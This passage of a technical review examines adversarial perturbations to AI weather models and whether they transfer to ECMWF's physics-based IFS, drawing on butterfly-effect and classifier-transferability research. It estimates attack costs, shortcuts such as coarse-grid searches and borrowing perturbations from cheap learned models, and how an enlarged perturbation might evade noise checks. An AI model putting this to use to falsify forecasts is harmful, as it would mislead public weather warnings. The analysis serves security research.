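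### The NeuralGCM heatwave

Whittaker and Di Luca started their search for a hotter version of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave from 21 June, eight days before the peak. They looked for the changes that would most raise the temperature at 1000 hPa over the last five days of an 11-day forecast. Their loss was, in simplified form,

loss = β × T_ref / T_region + penalty on the size of the perturbation,

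where T_region is the average temperature in the target area, T_ref is a fixed reference temperature, and β is a weight. A hotter forecast lowers the first term.

The temperature peaked at 37.0 °C after 50 steps and at 38.9 °C after 75. The extra heat came with a stronger version of the real event's weather pattern, in which large waves in the jet stream hold an area of high pressure in place. This mechanism is well known from real heatwaves, and a physics-based model should also reproduce it.

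The 75-step perturbation changes temperature by up to 5.0 °C and west–east wind by up to 5.6 m/s. Baño-Medina and colleagues, following Doyle's study, took typical maximum analysis errors to be about 1 °C and 1 m/s. By that standard, the local changes needed to produce the heatwave were around five times as large as an ordinary analysis error, although Whittaker and Di Luca find that their perturbations are mostly smaller than the differences among the 75 members of NeuralGCM's own ensemble. A weather service might notice such large local changes, and a successful run in the IFS would not show that a subtler perturbation also transfers.

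They repeated the search at 1.4° and again exceeded the hottest ensemble member. They computed a new perturbation for the finer grid, so this shows that the method works at both resolutions but doesn't show whether the same perturbation would work at both.

A physics-based model might respond more strongly than NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM doesn't represent how hot weather dries the soil, which then heats the air further, and Whittaker and Di Luca think this omission probably makes it underestimate the possible heat. The transfer ratio could exceed 100% if the high-pressure pattern also developed in the physics-based model.

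### The cost of attacking a physics-based model directly

Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, argue that adversarial perturbations for physics-based models exist but take too much time and money to find. They reason that it is much easier to compute a perturbation and predict its effect in a neural network, because neural networks are differentiable. They give no estimate of the time or money needed. They wrote the white paper at the technology company Eviden under a contract with ECMWF, which published it with a note that the views are the authors' own.

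Weather services have been computing gradients of physics-based models for decades, so "unfeasible" is too strong, although the general point is right. *Stable Emulation of an Entire Suite of Model Physics* (2021) lists ECMWF, the UK Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction among the users of 4D-Var, which uses adjoints.

The "key analysis error" studies described in the previous section went further and used such gradients to construct perturbations that reduced forecast error. Vonich and Hakim trace these studies to Rabier and colleagues in 1996 and Klinker and colleagues in 1998. An attacker would use the same method but replace the forecast error with another target, such as the wind over a city.

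Baño-Medina and colleagues report that in Doyle's study of the storm Xynthia, which used the physics-based model COAMPS, perturbations about the size of ordinary analysis uncertainty produced a storm even more extreme than the real one. *Maximizing simulated tropical cyclone intensity with action minimization* (2019) strengthened simulated tropical cyclones with the adjoint of WRF, a widely used regional model. The adjoint came from WRFPLUS, an open-source package, so at least one physics-based adjoint is available outside weather services.

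These studies show that a targeted search is possible, but not that it would be fast enough for a live forecast. After every few changes to the initial conditions, the attacker has to rerun the full model and linearise the adjoint around the new result. Hakim and Agrawal describe this repeated loop as the main computational burden in traditional models. With NeuralGCM, they could run 1,000 full forward and backward passes on one GPU.

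A rough calculation for the IFS shows how computing time depends on the number of gradient steps. At the full-resolution speed given in the first section, a two-day forecast takes about 7 minutes. Assuming the backward pass takes three times as long, one gradient, which requires both, takes about 28 minutes. Fifty steps would take about 23 hours, too long for a forecast that starts every six or twelve hours, and 1,000 steps would take more than two weeks.

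However, the attacker can easily compute a single gradient in that time, and for a small perturbation it gives the most effective direction. The attacker could also search on a coarser grid. Making the grid cells four times as wide cuts the number of columns by a factor of 16 and allows time steps about four times as long, which reduces the computation by a factor of around 64. Fifty steps would then take about 22 minutes on the same computer, but the resulting perturbation would have to transfer to the full-resolution model.

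Few people have both the IFS adjoint and a suitable supercomputer, so Mahendran and colleagues' conclusion is probably right in practice for a lone attacker. It is less convincing for a government with its own weather service, and the white paper itself mentions state actors who might manipulate their own satellites.

Physics-based models may also become easier to attack as they adopt learned parts. *Stable Emulation of an Entire Suite of Model Physics* replaced all the parameterisations in the main American global model with one neural network, and the model still produced stable, realistic forecasts from 24 start dates. According to the paper, such a network is easy to differentiate, which would make it simpler to build an adjoint for 4D-Var. An attacker could use the same adjoint to compute adversarial initial conditions.

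### Borrowing a perturbation from a learned model

If changes to initial conditions found with a learned model also worked against the IFS, an attacker could avoid most of this computation and would need neither the IFS's adjoint nor a supercomputer. Baño-Medina and colleagues computed SFNO's gradient within minutes on an ordinary processor. Vonich and Hakim's longest GraphCast searches, over 32 days of weather, took about four hours on one graphics chip.

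If an attack transferred only weakly to a physics-based model, the attacker would need a larger perturbation to get the same effect. At a hypothetical transfer ratio to the IFS of 25%, the perturbation would have to be four times as large, if the response stayed linear. Under the larger interpretation of Imgrund and colleagues' noise limit, their perturbation is about 0.07 times the typical background error. Four times that is 0.28, which is still well below the background error, but the total noise would rise by √(1 + 0.28²) − 1, or 3.8%, instead of 0.25%. A statistical check that misses the original attack would have a much better chance of detecting the enlarged one.

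## Whether perturbations that grow in physics-based models grow in learned ones

Researchers have tested the opposite direction more directly by giving learned models the same perturbations as a physics-based model. These perturbations were either random noise or samples of likely analysis error. They were neither adversarial nor error-reducing, so the results show how each kind of model responds to ordinary changes in the initial condition.

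### Large and tiny perturbations in Pangu-Weather

In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, the German Weather Service's physics-based model. They took their perturbations from ECMWF, which repeats its data assimilation many times with slightly altered observations and short forecasts, and uses the differences between the repeats to estimate the analysis error. They ran sets of five forecasts with these perturbations at full size and at 0.1% of full size, starting on 26 June 2021, when convection over North America was strong.

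They measured how far the forecasts drifted apart with the difference kinetic energy (DKE) of the wind at 300 hPa, about 9 km up:

DKE = var(u) + var(v),

where u and v are the two wind components and var is the variance across the five forecasts. DKE is a squared quantity, so a hundredfold rise means that the wind differences have grown tenfold.

With full-size perturbations, the two models roughly agreed. Pangu-Weather's DKE fell on the first day, then rose to 2.3 times its initial value by the end of the third, when ICON's was 1.9 times as high as Pangu-Weather's. The two models' maps of where the forecasts differed had a correlation of 0.56. This makes it plausible that a perturbation as large as the analysis error would transfer between them, but it doesn't give a transfer ratio. DKE is a variance and doesn't show the direction of a change, so the models could have equal DKE in the same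 places even if a perturbation strengthened the wind in ICON and weakened it in Pangu-Weather.

When the perturbations were cut to 0.1% of full size, DKE in Pangu-Weather rose 3.1-fold over three days, nearly the same growth as with full-size perturbations. ICON's DKE reached about 100,000 times Pangu-Weather's, so its wind differences were around 300 times as large. In ICON, tiny changes alter showers and thunderstorms within hours, and the differences then spread to larger weather systems. Smaller initial errors grow faster, so beyond some point a better analysis hardly extends the forecast. Selz and Craig call this the butterfly effect. Ordinary chaos, in which small and large errors grow at the same rate, occurs in both models.

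This fast growth would complicate a test of a very small adversarial perturbation in a physics-based model. In the highest-resolution ICON runs, DKE rose about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, so perturbations that started at a thousandth of the analysis error led to wind differences roughly a third the size of that error. Any tiny change would have a similar effect, whether or not an attacker had designed it. A test would therefore need random perturbations of the same size for comparison, to isolate the attack's effect.

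The comparison covers only one start date, largely because of the computing time it required. The set of ICON runs on a 2.5 km grid took 1.3 million processor-core hours, compared with 16 for each Pangu-Weather experiment.

### Newer models and numerical noise

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the 0.1% experiment with six learned models and with ICON at four resolutions. They also varied the perturbation size from 100% to 0.1% to see whether each model implies a limit to predictability. They defined the predictability time as the time DKE takes to reach a quarter of its eventual maximum in ICON. A model implies a limit if this time stops increasing as the perturbation shrinks.

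| Model | Early growth from 0.1% perturbations | Implied limit to predictability |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | Very fast at all four resolutions | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora | No faster than for large perturbations | None |
| FourCastNet, version 2 | Slightly faster on a graphics chip (GPU), not on an ordinary processor (CPU) | Unclear on a GPU, none on a CPU |
| NeuralGCM | Faster on a GPU, not on a CPU | About 17 days on a GPU, none on a CPU |
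| GraphCast | Closest to ICON, weaker on a CPU | About 15 days on a GPU, 17 on a CPU |
| GenCast | Slightly faster (GPU only) | Unclear |

GraphCast comes closest to ICON in this table, but largely because of rounding errors. GPUs run these models with reduced numerical precision, and the resulting errors can be larger than the 0.1% perturbations. GraphCast's early differences were spread evenly over the map, whereas ICON's were concentrated where it was raining. Switching from a GPU to a CPU made GraphCast's differences about five times smaller and eliminated the fast growth in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM.

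Within 12 hours, the strongest differences in ICON shifted from patterns about 500 km across to the smallest the model could resolve, and they later shifted back to larger ones. In the learned models without numerical noise, the strongest differences shifted to larger scales from the start. Smoothness alone can't explain why they differed from ICON, because ICON on an 80 km grid is about as smooth as most of the learned models and still had fast initial growth.

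After about 48 hours, DKE grew at similar rates in all the models. The learned models therefore seem to represent how errors grow in large weather systems, though they don't represent how tiny errors grow to that scale.

Newer ensemble models give more mixed results. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble versions of the AIFS and NeuralGCM with the IFS ensemble. For patterns 4,000 km across and larger, the spread grew realistically in all the models. At about 400 km, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and the AIFS started with about as much spread as the IFS, whose spread was already at its maximum. NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth as much and didn't catch up.

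FourCastNet 3 and the AIFS therefore look more realistic at 400 km than NeuralGCM, but this may be weak evidence of how they respond to a perturbation. Each learned model started from a single initial condition and produced its spread with internal random noise. A model can learn to add the right amount of noise without responding correctly to a change in its input.

### Why tiny errors grow slowly in learned models

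Selz and Craig trace the missing growth to the training data. The analyses used for training contain errors about a thousand times as large as the 0.1% perturbations. A network therefore can't learn from them which of two almost identical states leads to which outcome, and the best it can do is predict an average of the likely outcomes. Two inputs that differ by 0.1% should then give nearly the same forecast.

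Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, put more emphasis on what the training data leave out. They developed this explanation with Lorenz 96, a simple mathematical model with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast well but didn't show the butterfly effect. When the training data contained both kinds of variable at every time step, tiny errors grew quickly, and the forecast error for the slow variables was about seven times as large. The training data contained no analysis errors, so these can't be the only cause of the missing butterfly effect.

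They then looked for the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, running each of its four networks separately without changing any weights. With the 24-hour network, small perturbations grew slowly, as in Selz and Craig's first study. With the 1-hour network, they grew quickly and spread from small scales to large ones, but useful forecasts lasted 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

The 1-hour result reproduces the physics imperfectly. The fastest early growth wasn't always where it was raining, and the network eventually produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. But the result shows that the choice of time step can greatly change how a tiny perturbation grows, even between networks of the same family trained on the same reanalysis. An attacker who computed a very small perturbation on one of these networks couldn't assume it would work on another.

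### Random noise in GraphCast and FourCastNet

Vonich and Hakim's white-noise test of GraphCast, mentioned earlier, was a twin experiment, which compares pairs of forecasts started from nearly identical states. They used 20 dates in 2020 and noise about a quarter the size of the typical analysis error. After the initial decay, the differences in Z500 doubled about once a day until the paired forecasts were unrelated.

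The early decay may be realistic, because white noise in the height field has no matching wind and the real atmosphere would also disperse much of it. The experiment also doesn't test the butterfly effect well. In ICON, perturbations began to grow faster only when they were smaller than about 10% of the analysis error, and Vonich and Hakim's were larger, though their noise had a different structure.

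*Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence* (2025) reports a similar insensitivity to noise in the second version of FourCastNet. With Gaussian noise of up to 10% in the initial condition, the forecast track stayed close to the real track. Even at 50%, the forecast storm generally moved in the right direction. These results are useful evidence about faulty data but not about computed perturbations, because a hurricane's track depends mainly on the broad winds around it, which noise at individual grid points hardly changes.

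### Perturbations with a known physical effect

A researcher can choose a disturbance whose effect is already known from theory instead of adding noise. Hakim and Masanam did this with Pangu-Weather in 2024, in four experiments that started from steady, time-averaged conditions unlike any real day in the training data. A disturbance on the winter jet stream over the North Pacific grew into a realistic cyclone with fronts. When they changed only the height of the 500 hPa surface, the wind came into balance with it over about six hours. Weak low-pressure systems in the subtropical Atlantic became hurricanes if they were deep enough at the start and the air contained moisture.

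These results suggest that disturbances that grow in physics-based models also grow in Pangu-Weather, at least if they are large and simple. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also accept such tests as evidence that learned models capture some atmospheric dynamics. However, a learned model can produce a realistic type of response with the wrong strength, and an attack depends on that strength.

Singular vectors would provide a harder test. They are the initial perturbations that grow most over a chosen period, usually two days, in a linearised physics-based model. If L is the model's linear response, the leading singular vector is the perturbation δ that maximises

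|Lδ| / |δ|.

Singular vectors are the closest thing weather services have to a worst-case perturbation without a particular target. ECMWF adds them to the initial conditions of its IFS ensemble. An adversarial perturbation instead maximises the change in one chosen quantity, such as the wind over a city.

No published experiment seems to have run individual IFS singular vectors in a learned model and measured their growth. Selz and Craig left singular vectors out of their perturbations, but think most learned models can reproduce the growth these vectors describe. Their results support this indirectly. After 12 hours, the differences in the noise-free learned models correlated at more than 0.5 with those in the IFS ensemble, which does include singular vectors.

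The closest experiment is a 2026 study by Bülte and colleagues, which Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues summarise. They ran Pangu-Weather with perturbations derived from the IFS, with Gaussian noise, and with random fields designed to keep wind and pressure in balance. All three gave too little spread, and the balanced random fields gave the best ensemble forecasts. Perturbations that suit the IFS are therefore not necessarily the best for Pangu-Weather. However, these results score whole ensembles, so they don't show how much any one perturbation grew.

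### Exchanging analyses between models

The difference between two weather services' analyses is a perturbation, usually a fairly large one. In 2019, Magnusson and colleagues ran the same physics-based model from ECMWF's analysis and the American weather service's to measure the effect of the starting state, and ran different physics-based models from the same analysis to measure the effect of the model. The starting state accounted for most of the difference in average Z500 error, while the model accounted for most of the systematic error. This agrees with the earlier transplant experiments in the previous section.

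*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) applies half of this design to a learned model, running Pangu-Weather from both ERA5 and the IFS analysis. Both runs use the same network, so any difference between the forecasts comes from the starting state. Selz and Craig (2023) also tried both starting states and found that the choice made little difference to how perturbations grew in Pangu-Weather.

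That result is compatible with the finding that Pangu-Weather usually forecasts better from ERA5 than from operational analyses. Changing the analysis can make every forecast in a set less accurate without changing how quickly the forecasts drift apart. The choice of analysis may therefore matter less in a transfer experiment, as long as the control uses the same one.

### Could the atmosphere respond as GenCast did?

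At the largest size allowed, Imgrund and colleagues' adversarial perturbations raised GenCast's two-day forecast by an average of 30.7 m/s for wind and 24.6 °C for temperature. An order-of-magnitude check can show whether the real atmosphere might respond as strongly. The 0.25% noise limit can be read in two ways, which put the typical perturbation at 0.07 or 0.0025 times the background error. The check uses both values, though 0.07 is more likely, as explained earlier.

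Because the limit is global, the attacker can concentrate the perturbation near the target. One percent of the grid points cover roughly the area within 1,300 to 1,600 km of a city, depending on latitude. The table assumes a background error of 1 m/s, which is close to typical analysis errors. It shows the typical size of the perturbation and, in brackets, how many times larger the 30.7 m/s response is.

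| Where the perturbation is | Limit of 0.07 times the background error | Limit of 0.0025 times |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over the globe | 0.07 m/s (about 430) | 0.0025 m/s (about 12,000) |
| On 1% of grid points | 0.7 m/s (about 43) | 0.025 m/s (about 1,200) |
| On 0.1% of grid points | 2.2 m/s (about 14) | 0.08 m/s (about 390) |

These ratios exaggerate the growth because they compare the response at one place with an average over many, and a broad perturbation can converge on one place. A fairer comparison adds up the squared wind change over the whole globe before and after, as DKE does. The initial total is the same however the attacker distributes the perturbation. With the larger limit, the global average of the squared change starts at 0.07², or about 0.005 m²/s².

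The final total depends on the size of the false storm. If the storm changes the wind by 15 m/s within 400 km of the city, which is about 0.1% of the Earth's surface, the global average of the squared change is 0.001 × 15², or 0.225 m²/s². That is about 45 times the initial value. With the smaller limit, the same storm requires growth by a factor of about 36,000.

In ICON, difference kinetic energy from ordinary analysis errors grows only about threefold in two days. Singular vectors grow faster because they are chosen for their growth, and changes to temperature and moisture can also strengthen the wind. This measure alone therefore can't rule out 45-fold growth.

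In these experiments, only ICON shows growth on the scale of 36,000-fold, with tiny perturbations growing 100,000-fold. That growth couldn't produce the false storm, because the differences are small, spread across the world's rainy regions, and slow their growth while still smaller than the analysis error. An attacker also couldn't steer the growth towards one city, and GenCast hardly reproduces it.

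Even with the larger limit, the size and location of the response make an atmospheric explanation very unlikely. The 30.7 m/s is an average over 100 cities on random dates. The cities range from tropical ports to inland cities such as Leipzig, and most would have had no severe storm nearby. Changes of around 1 m/s or 1 °C seem unlikely to bring nearly hurricane-force winds to them within two days.

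The attack's geographic pattern also suggests that it exploits the learned model rather than real atmospheric error growth. Cities further from the equator needed larger perturbations. In the real atmosphere, large-scale errors tend to grow fastest in the mid-latitude storm belts, so an attack that exploited this growth should have been easier there. Imgrund and colleagues suspect that the grid's uneven spacing causes the pattern, which would make it a property of the model's input rather than of the weather.

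A smaller response could still be real. In the COAMPS simulations of Cyclone Xynthia, local changes of up to about 1 m/s in wind and 1 °C in temperature added a few metres per second to the wind in 36 hours. An adversarial perturbation that strengthened an existing storm by that much in a learned model might have a similar effect in the IFS.

### A defect, or a sign that large scales dominate?

Vonich and Hakim argue that slow growth at small scales may not be a defect. They used error-reducing perturbations to obtain GraphCast forecasts with some skill beyond 30 days, which no initial condition should have allowed if small-scale errors always ruined a forecast within about two weeks. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, so that predictability depends mostly on the large-scale part of the analysis.

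After their LoRA experiments, they questioned this argument themselves. A 30-day forecast fitted to a known outcome may show how adjustable GraphCast is rather than how predictable the atmosphere is.

Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more on this question. ICON's results are consistent across four resolutions, while the learned models' results differ from one another and, for some models, change with the processor used. Pangu-Weather's 1-hour and 24-hour networks also produce different growth rates for tiny errors in the same atmosphere, so at least one must be wrong. These results are good evidence that the learned models misrepresent small-scale growth, but they don't establish how strongly that growth affects large-scale weather.

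Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the missing growth is both a strength and a defect. A network trained on coarse data can learn the average effect of small scales on large ones without learning how quickly small errors grow. This helps it forecast large weather systems several days ahead, but makes it unreliable for estimating how far ahead weather can be predicted. They also warn that disagreement with a physics-based model doesn't prove a learned model wrong, since most of what researchers know about the butterfly effect comes from physics-based simulations.

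Perturbations about as large as the analysis error grow similarly in learned and physics-based models over the first few days, so the dispute makes little practical difference for them. It matters more for very small perturbations, and perhaps on unusual days. Selz and Craig mention heavy thunderstorms over North America and tropical cyclones that move into the mid-latitudes, where small errors may reach large weather systems sooner. On such days, a perturbation that hardly changes a learned model's forecast could change the IFS forecast much more.

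## What transfer, or its absence, says about its cause

GraphCast's error-reducing perturbations kept about a sixth to a third of their effect in Pangu-Weather. At least four things could explain why part of the effect transferred. They lead to different expectations for the IFS, where nobody seems to have tested such a perturbation yet.

### Four explanations

The atmosphere itself may be sensitive to the change. If a slight shift in a jet-stream trough determines whether a storm forms, any accurate model, learned or physics-based, should respond to it.

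Two learned models may also have picked up the same error from ERA5. Some of ERA5's errors come from observations and some from the IFS. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2013 study by Privé and Errico, who found that assimilation carries a model's systematic errors into the analysis where observations are sparse. A network trained on such an analysis can learn these errors as if they were real atmospheric behavior.

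Networks trained for similar tasks may rely on similar patterns even when their training data differ. Most learned weather models predict the next state on a grid and are trained to minimise squared error, so the same shortcuts reduce training error in all of them.

Finally, a perturbation may transfer because the models share a design. GraphCast and FastNet, another learned model, both pass messages through 16 layers on similar meshes, according to *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025), so they could have the same weak points. A shared input format also helps transfer, because the perturbation loses nothing in conversion.

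The table gives each explanation's prediction for a perturbation computed on an ERA5-trained network. "Tested" means someone has run a computed perturbation in such a receiver, and "indirect" means only related evidence exists. A test may still exist for entries marked "not found".

| Explanation | Another ERA5-trained model | Model trained on other data or on observations | Hybrid with a physical core | IFS |
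|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sensitivity of the atmosphere | Transfers (tested) | Transfers (not found) | Transfers (indirect) | Transfers (indirect) |
| Errors inherited from ERA5 | Transfers (tested) | Mostly fails (not found) | Transfers in part, through the learned component (not found) | Transfers only if the error came from the IFS (indirect) |
| Similar features from similar tasks and losses | Transfers (tested) | Transfers if task and loss are similar (not found) | Transfers in part (not found) | Mostly fails (not found) |
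| Shared architecture or input format | Transfers only between similar designs (tested on unlike designs) | Transfers only between similar designs (not found) | Mostly fails (not found) | Mostly fails (indirect) |

The tested cells all rely on the same few experiments. Three of the four explanations predict transfer to another ERA5-trained model, so partial transfer from GraphCast to Pangu-Weather does little to distinguish between them. But it is evidence that shared design isn't the whole explanation, because the two models differ in architecture, time step and inputs.

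Indirect evidence for a real sensitivity includes the broad match between SFNO and COAMPS for Cyclone Xynthia and the false hurricane that reappeared in finer versions of NeuralGCM. Transfer is harder to test on models trained directly on observations. ECMWF's prototype takes no analysis as input, so an experimenter would first have to turn the perturbation into altered observations.

### What research on classifiers adds

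In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations alter features that are predictive but fragile. In a two-class problem with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f(x) is predictive if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is fragile if a small perturbation of each input can reduce that average to zero or below.

To test the idea, they perturbed images slightly until a standard classifier put each one in a chosen class, then relabelled each image with that class. The whole set looks mislabelled to a person, yet a new classifier trained on it recognised unaltered images well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that really go with each class. Separately trained networks probably learn many of the same patterns, which would explain transfer.

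In weather data, a fragile pattern could be a faint but real precursor of a storm, or an artifact of the assimilation system. Either could help predict the next ERA5 state, and training gives a network no reason to prefer the real precursor. The theory therefore supports the idea that networks learn common features, but it doesn't establish whether those features belong to the atmosphere or only to the dataset.

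Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples don't use such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of trained weights. A perturbation that exploits such a blind spot should lose most of its effect even in a network of the same design trained from different random initial weights. This may be part of the reason GraphCast's perturbations have less effect in Pangu-Weather.

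Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many independent attack directions two classifiers share. They rely on a simple result about gradients. While the response is linear, the number of mutually perpendicular perturbations that each achieve at least a fraction α of the best possible effect is at most

1/α².

If the best perturbation of a given size warms a forecast by 5 °C, up to 100 perpendicular perturbations of that size can each warm it by 0.5 °C. An attacker can therefore choose among many perturbations, and a second model may respond to only some of them.

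Tramèr and colleagues found about 44 adversarial directions per image in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, and about 25 of them also fooled a second fully connected network. With two convolutional networks, the numbers were about 15 and 2. The shared fraction fell from 56% to 15% on the same task, so task and data alone don't determine how much transfers. Tramèr and colleagues also built a variant of the digit dataset on which attacks failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier.

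Demontis and colleagues predict transfer from the cosine between two models' gradients, which measures how closely the gradients agree but doesn't explain why. The gradients may align because both match the atmosphere's sensitivity or because both contain the same error. In their digit experiment, they trained the source and receiving classifiers on separate sets of 5,900 images, and attacks still transferred. Training two weather models on different decades of ERA5 would therefore be a poor way to rule out a shared cause, since both decades come from the same assimilation system.

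Demontis and colleagues also found that attacks transfer less well from a source model whose error surface changes a lot when it is retrained on another sample. The search for an attack then settles on a peak that other models don't have. GraphCast's long searches may have this problem, and retraining the source model would show whether they do.

### How a forecast differs from a class label

Two weather models that both respond to a perturbation may both be right, because the correct forecast depends on the initial state of the atmosphere. This differs from image classification, where a slightly altered picture of an 8 is still an 8, so a classifier that changes its answer is wrong.

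Classifiers also have decision boundaries, which can hide differences between models. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' digit experiments, the source model's boundary was 1.64 units away in the attack direction, and the receiving model's boundary differed from it by 0.32 on average. An attack of size 5 easily crosses both, so it counts as a complete success in each model even if one responds much more strongly than the other.

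Forecast values vary continuously, so partial transfer can be measured. Weather warnings, however, depend on a threshold. Suppose two models forecast 34 °C and the threshold for a heat warning is 35 °C. A perturbation that adds 5 °C in the source model and 1.2 °C in the receiving model triggers the warning in both, although the transfer ratio is only 24%.

*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on classifiers, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that untargeted attacks transfer much better than targeted ones. The same may be true of weather models, but the comparison is harder because chaos can amplify even small, random changes to the initial conditions, so a higher error alone doesn't show that an untargeted attack has transferred. A specific false storm at a chosen place is much less likely to appear by chance, at least within the first few days.

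### How alike learned models are

If learned models make the same errors, they may also respond to the same perturbations. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, compared the errors of ten learned models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and two versions of the AIFS. They started every model from ERA5 on 30 dates and compared its Z500 forecasts with ERA5.

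At each grid point they took the average error of the ten models as the shared part, and each model's departure from that average as its own part. The shared fraction of the squared error is

S / (S + D),

where S is the global average of the squared shared error and D that of the squared departures. Ten models with equally large, unrelated errors would score 0.10.

| Forecast day | Shared fraction of squared error | Average correlation between two models' errors |
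|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 7–8 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Garg and colleagues conclude that the limits of predictability and the way developers train models matter more than architecture. For transfer, though, a correlation of 0.5 is weaker evidence than it looks. Let u be the part of the real weather that none of the models forecast, and d₁ and d₂ the errors that two models add on their own. The forecast errors are then d₁ − u and d₂ − u. If u, d₁ and d₂ are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between the two forecast errors is

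var(u) / (var(u) + var(d)) = 0.5.

Two models can have strongly correlated errors simply because both missed the same weather. At day 15, when forecasts have lost most of their skill, the measured error correlation of 0.57 is barely above the 0.5 expected from two unrelated forecasts. That baseline would be somewhat higher if both forecasts were smoother than the real weather.

Some of the ten models compared are also related, since two are versions of the AIFS and three come from NVIDIA. Garg and colleagues deliberately left out physics-based models, though including them could have helped identify the cause. If the errors of an IFS forecast started from ERA5 correlated just as strongly with those of the learned models, training on ERA5 alone could hardly explain the correlation.

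There is better evidence that the loss function makes models alike. Garg and colleagues find that networks trained on squared error lose small-scale energy, whatever their architecture, while FourCastNet 3, trained on a score for ensembles, gains it. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which Subich and colleagues refined GraphCast's effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km by changing only its loss function. The two versions should respond differently to a small-scale perturbation, despite sharing an architecture and training data.

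Another similarity is harder to interpret. All ten models keep temperature and the height of pressure surfaces consistent with each other to almost the same degree, scoring about 0.89 to 0.90 out of 1. Garg and colleagues suggest that the networks learned this relation from ERA5's vertical structure. But the relation also holds in the real atmosphere, so the agreement could equally reflect physics.

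GraphCast and Pangu-Weather also have errors that they don't share. *Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts* (2025) measures how well each model reproduces two properties of a weather pattern, roughly how many ways it can evolve and how quickly it changes. For the first property, Pangu-Weather's one-step errors were largest in May, August and September, and GraphCast's in June and November. For the second, May was the only month in which both models' errors were among their largest. These differences are consistent with incomplete transfer, but monthly averages are weak evidence of how either model responds to a perturbation.

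Research on the networks' internal workings hasn't settled the matter either. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) compares layers within GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, but not between models. In *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, Richards and Balan (2025) found that simple classifiers could recover the land–sea boundary, extreme temperatures and atmospheric instability from Aurora's internal values. Even if every model represented these quantities, each could use them differently. The cosine between two weather models' gradients for the same forecast quantity would measure their similarity more directly than any of these methods.

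### Why success between two ERA5-trained models is ambiguous

An error in ERA5 shows how learned models can inherit a fault. Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, found that ERA5 is sometimes several degrees too warm over Ethiopia at 06:00 UTC, across an area about 1,000 km wide. Some stations there often report at 09:00 instead of 06:00, when the air is much warmer. The assimilation system compares these readings with its forecast for 06:00 and usually rejects them because they differ by more than 7.5 °C. On about 7% of dates in 2014–2016, however, it accepted enough of them to make ERA5 too warm across the whole region.

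Neither GraphCast nor ECMWF's own short forecasts reproduce these jumps. On unaffected days, however, GraphCast is 0.14 °C too warm over the region at that hour. Only about 1% of land regions of the same size have a larger warm bias, although cold biases of that size are common.

Christensen and colleagues conclude that GraphCast largely ignores the error. But a small bias is also what full absorption would look like. A network trained on squared error that can't tell which days ERA5 will be wrong does best by forecasting the average. If the false warming is 3 °C on 7% of days, that average is too warm by

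0.07 × 3 °C = 0.21 °C.

The measured 0.14 °C is two thirds of this, so GraphCast may have absorbed much of the error after all.

Pangu-Weather may have the same bias, although Christensen and colleagues tested only GraphCast. If so, a perturbation that cooled the region slightly could improve both models' forecasts by offsetting a shared error.

Training on different analyses doesn't necessarily remove a shared error. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) uses the operational version of GraphCast, which Google DeepMind trained on ERA5 and fine-tuned on IFS analyses from 2016 to 2021. This version would be a poor receiver for testing the effect of different training data, because ECMWF's operational analysis contains the same false warming over Ethiopia and fine-tuning on it would reinforce the error.

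### Why failed transfer is ambiguous

A perturbation can fail in a second model because it exploited a fault in the first or because of conversion losses. In the earlier calculation for Pangu-Weather, those losses limited the cosine to 0.64, so a measured ratio of 20% would be 31% of the possible maximum. If interpolation and smoothing in the first forecast step removed another half of the effect, the ratio would be about 62% of the remaining maximum. This rough calculation assumes equally sensitive models, but it shows that the ratio can be low even when the models agree fairly well.

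The receiving model may also forecast less well because the initial condition differs from the states it was trained on. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) notes that even modest differences can degrade a network's forecasts. An error-reducing perturbation could therefore correct a real error but bring no improvement, if the altered state causes new errors. The same degradation could make an untargeted attack appear to have transferred.

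A network can also learn to discount part of its input. When Christensen and colleagues started GraphCast from ERA5 states with the false warming of about 3 °C over Ethiopia, its forecasts six hours later were about 0.1 °C colder than those from unaffected states. GraphCast may have discounted the surface temperature because it didn't fit the air above it. If someone had computed this perturbation on another model, we would learn more about GraphCast than about the source model from its failure to transfer.

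Some perturbations would fail to transfer to the IFS because of the input format alone. The IFS calculates the temperature two metres above the ground from the temperatures of the surface and the lowest model level, rather than carrying it forward in time. An adversarial perturbation confined to this variable, like one that Arif and colleagues used successfully against FourCastNet, would therefore have no direct effect in the IFS.

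### An experiment to separate the explanations
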